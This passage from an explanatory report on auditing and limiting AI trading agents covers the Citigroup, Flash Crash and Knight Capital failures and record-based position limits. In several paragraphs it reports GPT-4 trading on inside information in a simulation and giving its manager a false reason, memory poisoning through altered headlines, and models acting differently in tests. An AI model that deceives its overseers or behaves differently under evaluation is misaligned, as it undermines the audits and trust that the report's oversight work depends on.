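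One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has since begun to fill the gap. The OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework covers banks' market activities and includes testing, auditability and internal audit. The OCC suggests controls should depend on how much harm an agent could do, so a simple agent that can start transactions may need stricter controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts text.

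None of these rules requires an outside auditor. They apply only to firms, so a Robinhood customer who connects an agent has no duty to have anyone check it.

### Ten firms under review

*Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025), by Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined how well ten firms that trade with their own money comply with RTS 6. FCA staff read the firms' latest self-assessments and validation reports, then requested more data and met the firms.

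All ten firms had adequate controls to check orders before sending them. Their stress tests varied much more. Some firms invented scenarios, some replayed past periods of market stress, and some did both. The better firms quickly added each new crisis to their test data. Others did not seem to consider a wide range of scenarios, or ran tests without any written procedure. Firms that bought their algorithms from a vendor relied on the vendor's simulations, and some of these firms did not understand well how the algorithms had been developed.

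Many firms reviewed an algorithm as if it were new before using it in a new market, even if it had traded elsewhere for years. This is sound practice, because an algorithm's record in one market may be a poor guide to its performance in another. Some firms also had outside auditors review their self-assessments, and these reviews often produced recommendations and a list of actions to track.

The FCA asked for formal assurances, called attestations, where it wanted to make sure a firm would improve. It revealed how many firms this involved only after a freedom of information request. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) puts the number at two and adds that the FCA had made no further data requests since the review.

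The review is useful as a catalogue of good and bad practice, but it rarely gives figures more exact than "some" or "many". A reader can't tell whether two firms or six had weak stress tests, or whether those firms later had more trouble than the others.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a British bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

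Several safeguards then failed. An outside price feed was down, so the software used −1 in place of the price, multiplied it by the number of units, and displayed a value of −58 million, which looked right to the trader. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed every warning that traders could override. One of these should have shown the basket's total value, but because the feed was down, it showed only that the value "cannot be found".

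The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what became of the order:

| What happened | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Limits that no trader can override blocked | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading algorithm did not accept | 7 | $7bn |
| The algorithm's controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| No control stopped | 42 | $24.6bn |

The algorithm was meant to spread the sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. A monitoring desk had received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. Another team sent an email 20 minutes after the cancellation.

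Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The regulators say only that the fall coincided with the orders. If the orders caused it, one firm's typing error created a stress episode for everyone else under the 4% criterion.

Controls stopped 94% of the order by value, but a firm limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had such a limit, set at $4 billion, and had used one since 2013. The London desk had none. An auditor who compared the two desks' settings could have found the gap in an afternoon.

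Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far. Staff had loosened the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because the COVID-19 crash kept causing large price moves. Nobody reviewed the setting for the next two years, so the safeguard was still weaker when the next crisis came. An auditor would find this by comparing the current settings with the original ones, but not by looking at a record of Citigroup's trading in 2020.

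The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, a total of £61.6 million after a 30% discount for settling. The law firm Linklaters points out in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* that the FCA concentrated on the events of that day, while the PRA used a series of incidents to make a case about the firm's controls.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) covers four years and includes three earlier incidents:

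- In May 2018, staff sent a large purchase to a closing auction without the matching sale. The price jumped, and the firm lost $2.7 million when it fell back the next morning.
- In November 2020, a software update applied clients' price limits to the firm's own orders by mistake. The loss was minor.
- In May 2021, the firm's software began generating about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange noticed, but the firm needed another 18 minutes to stop the orders, which by then numbered over a million. Four months earlier, staff had asked for the removal of a redundant check, and a bug had disabled the control against duplicate orders along with it. A disabled control sends no alerts, so the monitoring team saw nothing wrong.

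A record limited to large losses would probably have left out all three. The PRA treated them, its own warnings to the firm, and the findings of Citigroup's internal auditors as repeated evidence of the same weakness. In August 2020 the auditors reported that nobody monitored overrides of warnings in the order system the trader later used. They wrote that this could lead to mistaken orders and "potentially cause market disruption". That November, they judged only 61% of the controls they tested on the trader's desk effective, compared with 79% of a smaller set in 2018.

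The auditors had therefore found one of the main weaknesses 21 months before it mattered. Citigroup fixed most of the problems they reported but did not fix this one in time. The auditors also missed problems. A November 2020 audit judged another desk's monitoring of alerts to be effective, but on 2 May 2022 that desk, covering for colleagues on leave, failed to escalate the 284 alerts.

The firm's testing had a related flaw. It checked each system separately and never followed an order through all of them. The damage came from the combination of a missing price feed, overridden warnings and alerts that nobody escalated, each in a different place. An LLM agent that fills in the wrong field could set off a similar chain of failures, with no trader to notice the result.

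### When the decisions don't repeat

An auditor can rerun a fixed algorithm and expect the same order every time. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which Raffi Khatchadourian reran AI agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times, across three financial tasks. The leading models repeated their decisions 50 to 96% of the time. Small models almost always repeated theirs, but their answers were right only 20 to 42% of the time. An owner who chose a model because it was easy to audit could therefore get one that trades badly.

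A single replay of an LLM agent's decision therefore proves little. The auditor should run it many times and count how often the recorded order comes up. If that order was a sale and the agent sells in 21 of 30 replays, the original decision was typical. If the agent never sells in 30 replays, the chance of a sale under the replay conditions is below about 10%, at 95% confidence. Either the original decision was rare or the replay differs from the original, perhaps because the log is incomplete or the AI company has updated the model. If the company has retired the model, the auditor can't replay the decision at all.

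Asking the agent for its reasons is a poor substitute. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, researchers put GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in charge of a simulated portfolio, pressed it to perform well and gave it inside information. The model traded on that information most of the time, and it usually gave its manager a false reason. An auditor who relied on that explanation would have approved an illegal trade. In other tests, on financial classification tasks, models misidentified the inputs that had driven their answers, which suggests that an explanation can be false even when there is nothing to conceal.

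Ren and colleagues rank evidence by how far it is outside the agent's control, from broker or exchange records at the top to the agent's own account at the bottom. They argue that an auditor needs five things to reconstruct a decision: its inputs with the time of each, the agent's stated reasoning, the purpose and permission behind the order, the model's version and settings, and any human approval or override. By their provisional count, the most complete study they surveyed recorded three of the five.

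An audit also needs a log of the agent's memory. Ren and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an agent reads an altered headline, stores the belief that a company's outlook is good, and buys its shares on two later days. The auditor can connect those purchases to the headline only if a log shows when the agent stored the belief and which decisions used it. In an experiment with TradeTrap, corrupted memories persisted from one session to the next.

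Some of this is easier if the model never has the authority to trade. In a design by Gong, Samawi and Medda, which the survey also covers, the model can only propose an order. A separate program checks the proposal against the agent's permissions and issues a one-time approval for that exact trade. In tests with 36 unauthorised actions, an agent without this separation accepted all 36, one with the rules in its instructions accepted 20, and the separated system accepted none. The separated system also let through all eight legitimate orders. The designers chose the test cases themselves, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how well it would withstand a determined attacker. The design helps an auditor because the reason for each approval is in ordinary code.

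Current law leaves much of this evidence unprotected. American brokers must keep their records in a form that reveals later changes, but Ren and colleagues note that the rule leaves unclear whether an agent's instructions, memory and reasoning count as records. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems, and its list of those doesn't include algorithmic trading. Even if it did, six months is a short time when severe episodes come years apart. An owner who wants a stress record that anyone can audit has to start keeping everything before the first episode.

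### How far to trust an audit

The client usually chooses the auditor, pays the bill and supplies much of the data. The best-known evidence on how this affects audits comes from a field experiment on factory emissions in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues. Instead of letting factories hire their own auditors, the researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A brokerage or regulator could assign auditors of trading agents in the same way.

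Auditors can also mistake good paperwork for good behaviour. Citigroup had a policy that a committee must approve changes to certain trading limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed one such limit about 985 times without approval, not knowing they needed it. An auditor who read only the policy would have judged the control sound. An auditor could also wrongly conclude that a firm doesn't test its algorithms, since some firms in the FCA's review did test theirs but had never written down how. Under the American guidance on model risk, internal auditors are responsible for judging whether a bank's procedures are rigorous and in use, but generally not for repeating the validation, so they may never run the model themselves.

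It is much harder to show that audited firms fail less often. The FCA's review doesn't compare the later failures of firms with and without outside auditors, and ten firms would be far too few for that comparison. Suppose audits halve the chance of a serious trading failure from 10% to 5% a year. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 435 years of data on each group, counting each firm's years separately. Ten firms, half of them audited, would take 87 years to produce that much data. Larger firms may also be more likely to hire auditors and more exposed to failure, which could make audits look useless or even harmful.

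The Citigroup case can't show how often a bad audit is followed by a failure. Its auditors look far-sighted because the regulators went back through their reports after a failure. Auditors at other firms may have issued equally worrying reports before years without one, and no regulator published a notice about those. To find the rate, a supervisor would have to collect all the reports first and then count the failures that followed.

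## What can an investigation establish after an incident?

A post-incident review examines a failure or near miss to find out what happened, why, and what should change. It can sometimes explain a single failure completely, but like the regulators' notices on Citigroup, it can't show how often failures occur. Researchers still disagree about what caused the US flash crash of 2010, but investigators traced the 2012 losses at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, to a single server.

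### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Investors were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index, and it trades only on an exchange run by CME Group in Chicago.

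The company used an algorithm that was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought at first, as did arbitrageurs, who sold the matching shares or SPY, the fund that tracks the same index, against the futures they bought. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price was falling fast. At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds.

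The E-mini then began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9%.

This account comes from the staff of two regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) appeared 12 days after the crash. The final joint report followed on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

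According to the joint report, the large sale started the chain of events. The report explained that the algorithm treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling, when much of that volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth. This extra volume made the algorithm sell faster. In the 14 seconds before the pause, those traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using methods that took account of price and time.

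### Rival explanations

The exchange objected the next day. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the sale made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of the selling in the steepest three and a half minutes, and that more than half of the sale took place while prices were rising. The regulators' figures support the last point, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45.

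The comparison with total volume is less convincing, because a contract that changes hands ten times counts ten times. A better comparison is between the size of the sale and what other traders were willing to hold. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined the trades of over 15,000 accounts and identified 16 high-frequency traders by how often they traded and how little they held. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while in the minutes before the crash longer-term investors sold roughly 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought. CME Group also had a commercial interest in the answer, since the regulators had traced the trigger to its market.

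Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as over the previous three days. An unchanged pattern can still do harm in a thin market, so this finding does not clear them, although it is sometimes read that way. Shortly before the trading pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier in the decline, and prices dropped significantly further. The joint report drew on an early draft of this research, so the two are not independent evidence.

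Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen looked at the links between exchanges instead. Arbitrageurs normally buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, which lets a seller on one exchange reach buyers on the others. Menkveld (2017) describes in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* how prices on different exchanges moved apart seconds before the crash, for both the index products and the 31 hardest-hit shares. Once the links failed, the large seller could reach only the buyers in its own market. At one point the E-mini cost over 1% less than SPY. Yueshen estimates in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that this cost the seller $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or 2.4 to 5.6% of the value of the sale, and calls the seller a victim of the crash.

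A trader can start a crash and also lose money in it, so the seller's losses don't settle whether the seller started this one. The timing is better evidence, but whatever was straining the market could have both disrupted the arbitrage and pushed prices down. Menkveld and Yueshen rightly describe their evidence as "suggestive" in their *Management Science* article, also called *The Flash Crash*.

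### A new suspect after five years

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader from west London. American regulators were alleging for the first time that manipulation had played a role in the crash, Fortune (2015) reported. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he meant to cancel, so that other traders would see selling pressure that wasn't real. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) alleges that he began planning an automated system for this in June 2009.

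The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao had contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash, a narrower claim than many headlines made. The following January, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) analysed that day's trading by the millisecond in *The Flash Crash*. They considered it "highly unlikely" that his orders had caused the crash, Fortune (2016) reported. In November 2016 Sarao agreed to pay over $38 million and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book on several days, including 6 May 2010, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

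His admission does not establish what caused the crash either. He made it as part of a settlement, and it concerns the order book rather than the crash. The complaint covers more than four years of similar trading, and the market collapsed like this on only one day in that period. His orders might still have made the difference on a day when buyers were already scarce.

The accepted explanation therefore changed from one large sale to a combination of that sale, thin markets, broken links between exchanges and a manipulator. The parties even remembered the first investigation differently. CME Group (2015) responded to the arrest by recalling that regulators had agreed the futures market did not cause the crash, although the joint report had placed the triggering sale in that market. Yueshen later summed up the state of knowledge as "We still don't understand the true cause."

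### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, took each customer order and split it into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out how the router failed:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers |
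| 2005 | Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installed new code for a retail trading programme, and a technician missed one of eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sent the first of 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping |
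| In the next 45 minutes | Staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which then failed in the same way |

The new code reused an old switch, which turned on the new retail function on seven servers but turned on Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg no longer had a working counter, so it kept trading after an order was complete. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. Closing those positions cost over $460 million, roughly $10 million for each minute of the failure.

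The incident also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million.

Knight's failure had nothing to do with market stress. The S&P 500 ended the day about 0.3% lower. A stress record that includes only market falls of 4% or more would leave out the most expensive hour in Knight's history, and an evaluator who read only that record could have called the router safe. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a borderline case under the same criterion. The S&P 500 closed only 3.2% down, so the day counts only if the evaluator measures the fall to the day's lowest point instead of the close. An owner should therefore keep a separate list of failures on ordinary days, because the same software can also fail in a crash. These failures don't belong in a failure rate per stress episode.

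### Why one cause is settled

Knight's eight servers amounted to an experiment. They all received the same kind of orders on the same morning, and only the one with the old code failed. When staff made the disastrous decision to remove the new code from the other seven, those failed too. Changing one thing had reproduced the failure, which is about as strong as evidence of a cause can get. Engineers could also repeat the test afterwards, since the old code would do the same thing every time. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings when it settled, but this evidence leaves little doubt about the mechanism.

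Nobody can rerun the flash crash without the large sale, so an investigator has to guess how other traders would have responded. Over 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini alone that week, and most of their owners would have acted differently if the price had moved differently. Simulations of the crash also depend on guesses about how traders behave. Several causes may also have been necessary together. If removing either the sale or the shortage of buyers would have prevented the crash, each has a fair claim to be "the" cause.

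A failure inside one system is thus much easier to explain than one that arises from the interaction between systems. Trading agents could fail in either way. If one customer's agent misreads an instruction and empties the account, a good log may be enough to establish what happened. If thousands of agents sell the same share within minutes, investigators will face the same problem as in 2010, and it will be harder because a language model may not make the same decision again when given the same input.

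### How to carry out a review

In the first hour of a review, the people trying to stop the failure may destroy evidence the review needs. Staff should stop the system from trading, then copy its code, settings, logs and open orders before they change anything. For an LLM agent, the copy should contain everything an auditor would need to reconstruct its decisions. The copy should also include orders that never led to a trade. Kirilenko and colleagues used data that contained only completed trades, so spoofed orders that Sarao cancelled would not have appeared in them.

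The next step is to build a timeline on a single clock. CME Group gives the bottom of the flash crash as 13:45:28 and the regulators give it as 2:45:28 p.m., because Chicago is an hour behind New York. When Kirilenko and colleagues quote the regulators' joint report, they label one of its New York times as Chicago time. A two-second error between an exchange's clock and a broker's is harder to spot than an hour's error, and it could make an effect appear to come before its cause. The timeline should also start early enough, which in Knight's case meant nine years before the loss.

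The reviewers can then test counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened if one thing had been different. The SEC lists several for Knight, including that a second technician checking the installation could have found the missed server and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Either check would have prevented this failure but few other failures.

A working position limit would have helped against far more kinds of bugs. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The positions reached $6.65 billion in about 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. A connected limit would have stopped the router almost at once, whatever the bug. Staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring screen that gave no automatic alerts, did not display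 the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

This is why reviewers separate the trigger from the conditions that let it do damage. Knight's trigger was one technician's omission. The conditions included the old code, the unconnected limit and the lack of any procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Triggers vary from one incident to the next, but the same conditions can turn many different triggers into large losses. People can also improve the conditions without agreeing on the trigger. In June 2010, for example, about five weeks after the flash crash and months before the joint report, the SEC approved pauses in the trading of single stocks after sharp price moves.

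Knight had a chance to learn this in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand". Ten months later a different system failed, and Knight lost about 60 times as much.

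Finally, someone has to check that the fixes are made and still work a year later. The SEC required Knight to hire an independent consultant, who would send a report to both the regulator and the firm, and to set a date for adopting each recommendation. Such deadlines are meant to prevent delays like the one at Citigroup, where auditors' warnings about overrides went unheeded for 21 months.

### Judging people who didn't know the ending

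Knight had not designed the 97 emails about a disabled function to serve as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. The emails look like an obvious warning to someone who knows about the loss, but a reviewer judging whether it was careless to ignore them would want to know how many similar emails arrived on mornings when nothing went wrong. The SEC's order doesn't include that number.

Psychologists call this problem hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were not told the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who read the same description with an added sentence saying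 the British had won gave it 57%. People told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among people who didn't know the ending. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias remained.

Telling reviewers to be fair is therefore not enough. A firm could give an engineer the logs from ten mornings, including the one before the failure, without saying which is which, and ask which mornings warranted action. If the engineer picks out the right morning, the warning was visible at the time. If the engineer flags eight of the ten, the staff who ignored the warning were probably used to false alarms, and improving the alert matters more than correcting the staff.

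Outcome bias is the related mistake of judging a decision by its result even when the result depended on chance. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested for it in 1988. In one case, a physician decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it had an 8% risk of killing him. On a scale from −3 to +3, students rated the decision nearly a point higher when the patient lived than when he died, although the physician had the same information either way. Most of the students whom Baron and Hershey asked agreed that the outcome should not count.

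Outcome bias can make an owner dismiss a sensible agent after one unlucky loss, or keep one that broke its position limit and made money. To correct for it, the reviewers should ask the same questions about a few decisions that turned out well. Otherwise the firm will investigate reckless decisions only after they lose money.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have become a failure but didn't, such as an oversized order that a control blocked. James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz discussed near misses in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), a paper on how organisations can learn from events that hardly ever happen. Airliners rarely collide, for example, but they come too close to each other far more often, and each near miss contains much of the same information as a collision about what goes wrong.

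Counting near misses can make a small sample more useful. Suppose an agent breaks no position limits in a year, but the log records 20 attempts to do so, all blocked by a separate control. A list of failures would omit these attempts, which show that the agent disregards its limit about 20 times a year and that the account's safety depends entirely on the control.

The owner can then test the control separately. If the owner sends it 1,000 oversized test orders and it blocks them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. If the agent attempts 20 oversized orders a year, that means at most 0.06 breaches a year, or one in about 17 years. No owner could get such a figure by waiting for breaches. The estimate holds only if the test orders resemble the real ones and the agent keeps behaving as it has, and a crash could make both assumptions false.

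The owner could also take too much reassurance from the same 20 blocked orders. By themselves, they are compatible with a control that misses 14% of such orders. A control that bad would let through at least one of the next 20 with 95% probability.

March and colleagues saw that an avoided collision is evidence both of danger and that the safeguards work, and that an organisation can choose which to believe. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed in 2008 that people tend to choose the more comfortable interpretation. In one of their experiments, people evaluated the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped disaster by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In another, people directing a vehicle on Mars had to decide whether to drive on through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier drives in such weather had ended without damage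 were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same figures for the chance of a breakdown.

An agent that bought heavily in a crash and avoided a loss only because prices rebounded was lucky, and its result can give the owner false comfort. To prevent this, the owner can define a near miss in advance, for example as a drawdown between 5 and 10% or any order that a control blocked, and review each one as if the loss had happened.

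### What firms must report

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to report major technology incidents to their supervisor. Firms must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. They must send an update within the next 72 hours, and a final report with the root cause within a month of that update.

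Firms in Britain have a broader but vaguer duty to tell the FCA about anything it would reasonably expect to hear about, which would include a trading failure like Knight's. In December 2024, British regulators proposed adding standard incident reports, submitted in stages much like the EU's.

In the United States, the duty to report an incident depends on the type of firm. Exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading platforms must notify the SEC immediately of significant system problems and follow up in writing within 24 hours. The SEC proposed extending this rule to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours. Listed companies must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but that rule concerns intrusions, so it would not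 cover a firm's own faulty code.

These rules mostly cover system failures and attacks. If an agent runs without a fault and sells everything at the bottom of a crash, the sale may not count as an incident under any of them. Private owners of agents have no duty to report. Most reports are confidential, so other firms learn little from them, although the EU's supervisory authorities must publish an anonymized summary each year.

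### Why a database gives no failure rate

Public databases of AI incidents fill some of the gap, but they are easy to misuse because some entries cover tests or warnings rather than actual incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects cases from news articles. One entry, *Bank of England Stress-Tests AI Risks to UK Financial Stability*, describes a programme of tests, and according to its AI-written summary, no harm has occurred. Another, *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks*, covers a warning by the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, that agents acting identically could cause a market meltdown.

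The monitor labels both entries as a "hazard", its term for a plausible future harm, and uses "incident" for harm that has happened. This is reasonable for tracking concerns, but a count of all entries about AI trading would combine a central bank's precautions with the failures the bank hopes to prevent, and would rise as regulators became more careful.

Removing the hazards still wouldn't give a failure rate. The monitor depends on news coverage, and a newspaper is much more likely to report a $460 million loss than a customer's loss of $1,700. A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of systems running or the number of stress episodes they faced. Suppose a database lists 12 failures for one trading agent and three for another. If 100,000 accounts use the first and 5,000 use the second, the second has failed five times as often per account. Brokerages know how many accounts use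 each agent, but a database built from news articles doesn't include those counts.

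## How much should an AI be allowed to trade while its record is short?

A convincing stress record takes decades to build, and a system can build one only by trading. The owner therefore has to choose a position size before knowing how often the system fails. One crash can ruin the owner if the position is too large, while too small a position gives up any profit a larger one would have earned.

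There are four main ways to decide. The owner can start with a low limit and raise it as the record grows, or demand proof from tests before any real trading. A third way is to set hard limits that apply regardless of the record. The fourth is for the law to leave the choice to owners and senior managers and make them pay for any damage the AI causes.

### Limits that grow with the record

Trading firms often start junior traders with a small limit and raise it as results come in. The same idea works for software. Suppose the owner accepts an expected loss of $1 million per stress episode, and a failure costs half the position. If the probability of failure is p and the position is S, the expected loss is p × S/2, so the largest acceptable position is $2 million divided by p. A cautious owner uses the upper bound for p.

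With no record, the upper bound on the chance of failure is 100% and the limit is $2 million, because certain failure would cost $1 million. The limit rises to about $7.7 million after ten clean episodes (upper bound 26%) and about $40 million after 59 (upper bound 5%). Each further clean episode adds about $670,000. At two clean episodes a year, the limit would take about 30 years to reach $40 million.

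The limit depends heavily on what counts as one clean episode of one system:

| What happens to the record of ten clean episodes | Upper bound | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | $7.7 million |
| The ten turn out to be five pairs, each with a single cause | 45% | $4.4 million |
| The developer replaced the model after the sixth | 53% | $3.8 million |
| The developer replaces the model after the tenth | 100% | $2.0 million |
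| The system fails in an eleventh episode | 36% | $5.5 million |

After the failure in the last row, the system needs six more clean episodes, or about three years, to get its limit back above $7.7 million. Ignoring clustering makes the limit far too high: the vendor who counted 20 accounts in ten episodes as 200 observations would calculate a limit of about $135 million.

Model updates cause the most trouble for LLM agents. If the owner changes models once a year, each version goes through about two episodes, and the limit never rises above $2.6 million. An owner could be tempted to keep an outdated model to preserve its limit, even if the new one fixes a dangerous fault. It would be better to run both for a while, with the old version at its earned limit and the new one starting at $2 million.

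The most serious objection is that an expected loss is only an average. If the system fails in the eleventh episode with $7.7 million at stake, the owner loses $3.9 million, nearly four times the expected loss they accepted. After 59 clean episodes, the first failure costs $20 million. The rule therefore gives its largest limits to systems like Foster and Young's mimic, which gain steadily for years and then lose everything. A record built on small positions may also not apply to larger ones, since a system that sold $2 million of shares without trouble may not find buyers for $40 million.

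The limit also does not show that the trade is worth making. If there are two episodes a year and each failure loses half the position, the expected yearly loss, as a share of the position, equals the probability of failure per episode. An agent that otherwise earns 3% a year more than the owner's alternative therefore breaks even only if it fails in no more than 3% of episodes. Showing this from the record alone would take 99 episodes without a failure, or about 50 years. The $1 million is best understood as what the owner will pay to find out how the agent behaves.

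Strictly, expected loss is calculated from the average failure probability, and a less cautious owner could use that instead of the upper bound. Under the uniform prior, the average is 8.3% after ten clean episodes, which raises the limit to $24 million. The choice between the average and the upper bound affects the limit more than several years of extra data would.

### Harm beyond the account

The calculation covers only the owner's money. Suppose 1,000 owners run the same model, and all went through the same ten crashes without a failure. Each calculates a limit of $7.7 million, for a total of $7.7 billion. They all rely on the same ten episodes, so if those episodes made the model look safer than it is, every owner's limit is too high. In the eleventh crash they could lose $3.9 billion together, even if every account stayed within its limit, and their selling would lower the price for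 everyone else.

Limiting the model's total positions across all accounts would solve part of this. An authority that accepted an expected loss of $100 million per episode would allow about $770 million in total, or $770,000 for each of the 1,000 owners. Each brokerage sees only its own customers, so someone would have to add up the positions across brokerages. The cap would still count only the losses of the agents' owners. Outsiders who have to sell into the same falling market also lose money, and how much they lose depends on how many buyers are left, which no account's record shows.

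### Proof before trading

The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee has called on the Bank of England and the FCA to conduct "AI-specific stress testing", so that firms are ready for AI-driven market shocks. In the Bank's reply of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the committee's view that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, but agreed that stress tests are valuable. The Bank is adding AI scenarios to its broader stress tests and its cyber tests, and is developing simulations to study when trading agents herd.

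Tests of this kind measure whether firms and markets can withstand a shock. A well-capitalised firm could pass while using a very bad agent, so passing doesn't show that the agent is fit to trade.

Jonathan Hall's *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) discussed how firms' use of AI models could endanger financial stability. Hall was an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for risks to the whole financial system. According to a summary by the law firm Ashurst, he thought stress tests of algorithms should be adversarial, should not assume that neural networks behave smoothly, and should reveal an algorithm's reaction function, meaning how its trading changes as the market changes. A tester might search for the sequence of prices and headlines that makes an agent sell the most, instead of replaying March 2020. Such a search can find dangers that no past crisis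 contained, but finding none may only mean that the tester didn't search long enough.

An agent may also behave well only because it is in a test. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum in June, Breeden (2026) said that models may become harder to evaluate, given evidence that some already act differently in tests. If an agent does this, more testing of the same kind won't help much, because every run has the same flaw.

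Good test results can even add to the danger. In the July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee noted that autonomous systems are hard to validate and keep within bounds in markets where economic relationships can change quickly. But it expected that firms might rely more directly on AI once it outperformed older models in tests, which could make their trading more alike. Tests are therefore more useful for rejecting an agent than for approving one. An agent that breaks its loss limit in a simulated crash has a real fault, whatever information it had about the simulation.

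### Limits that ignore the record

A hard limit protects the owner even if the record is misleading and the tests were poor. Littlewood and Strigini recommended this approach for critical software. Controls outside the language model also did well in the simulated crashes.

In her June speech, Breeden considered the idea for whole markets. The Bank is studying whether AI agents create a need for a market-wide safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would slow or halt trading when faulty models set off a crash. She presented this as a subject for research and did not propose a rule. By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

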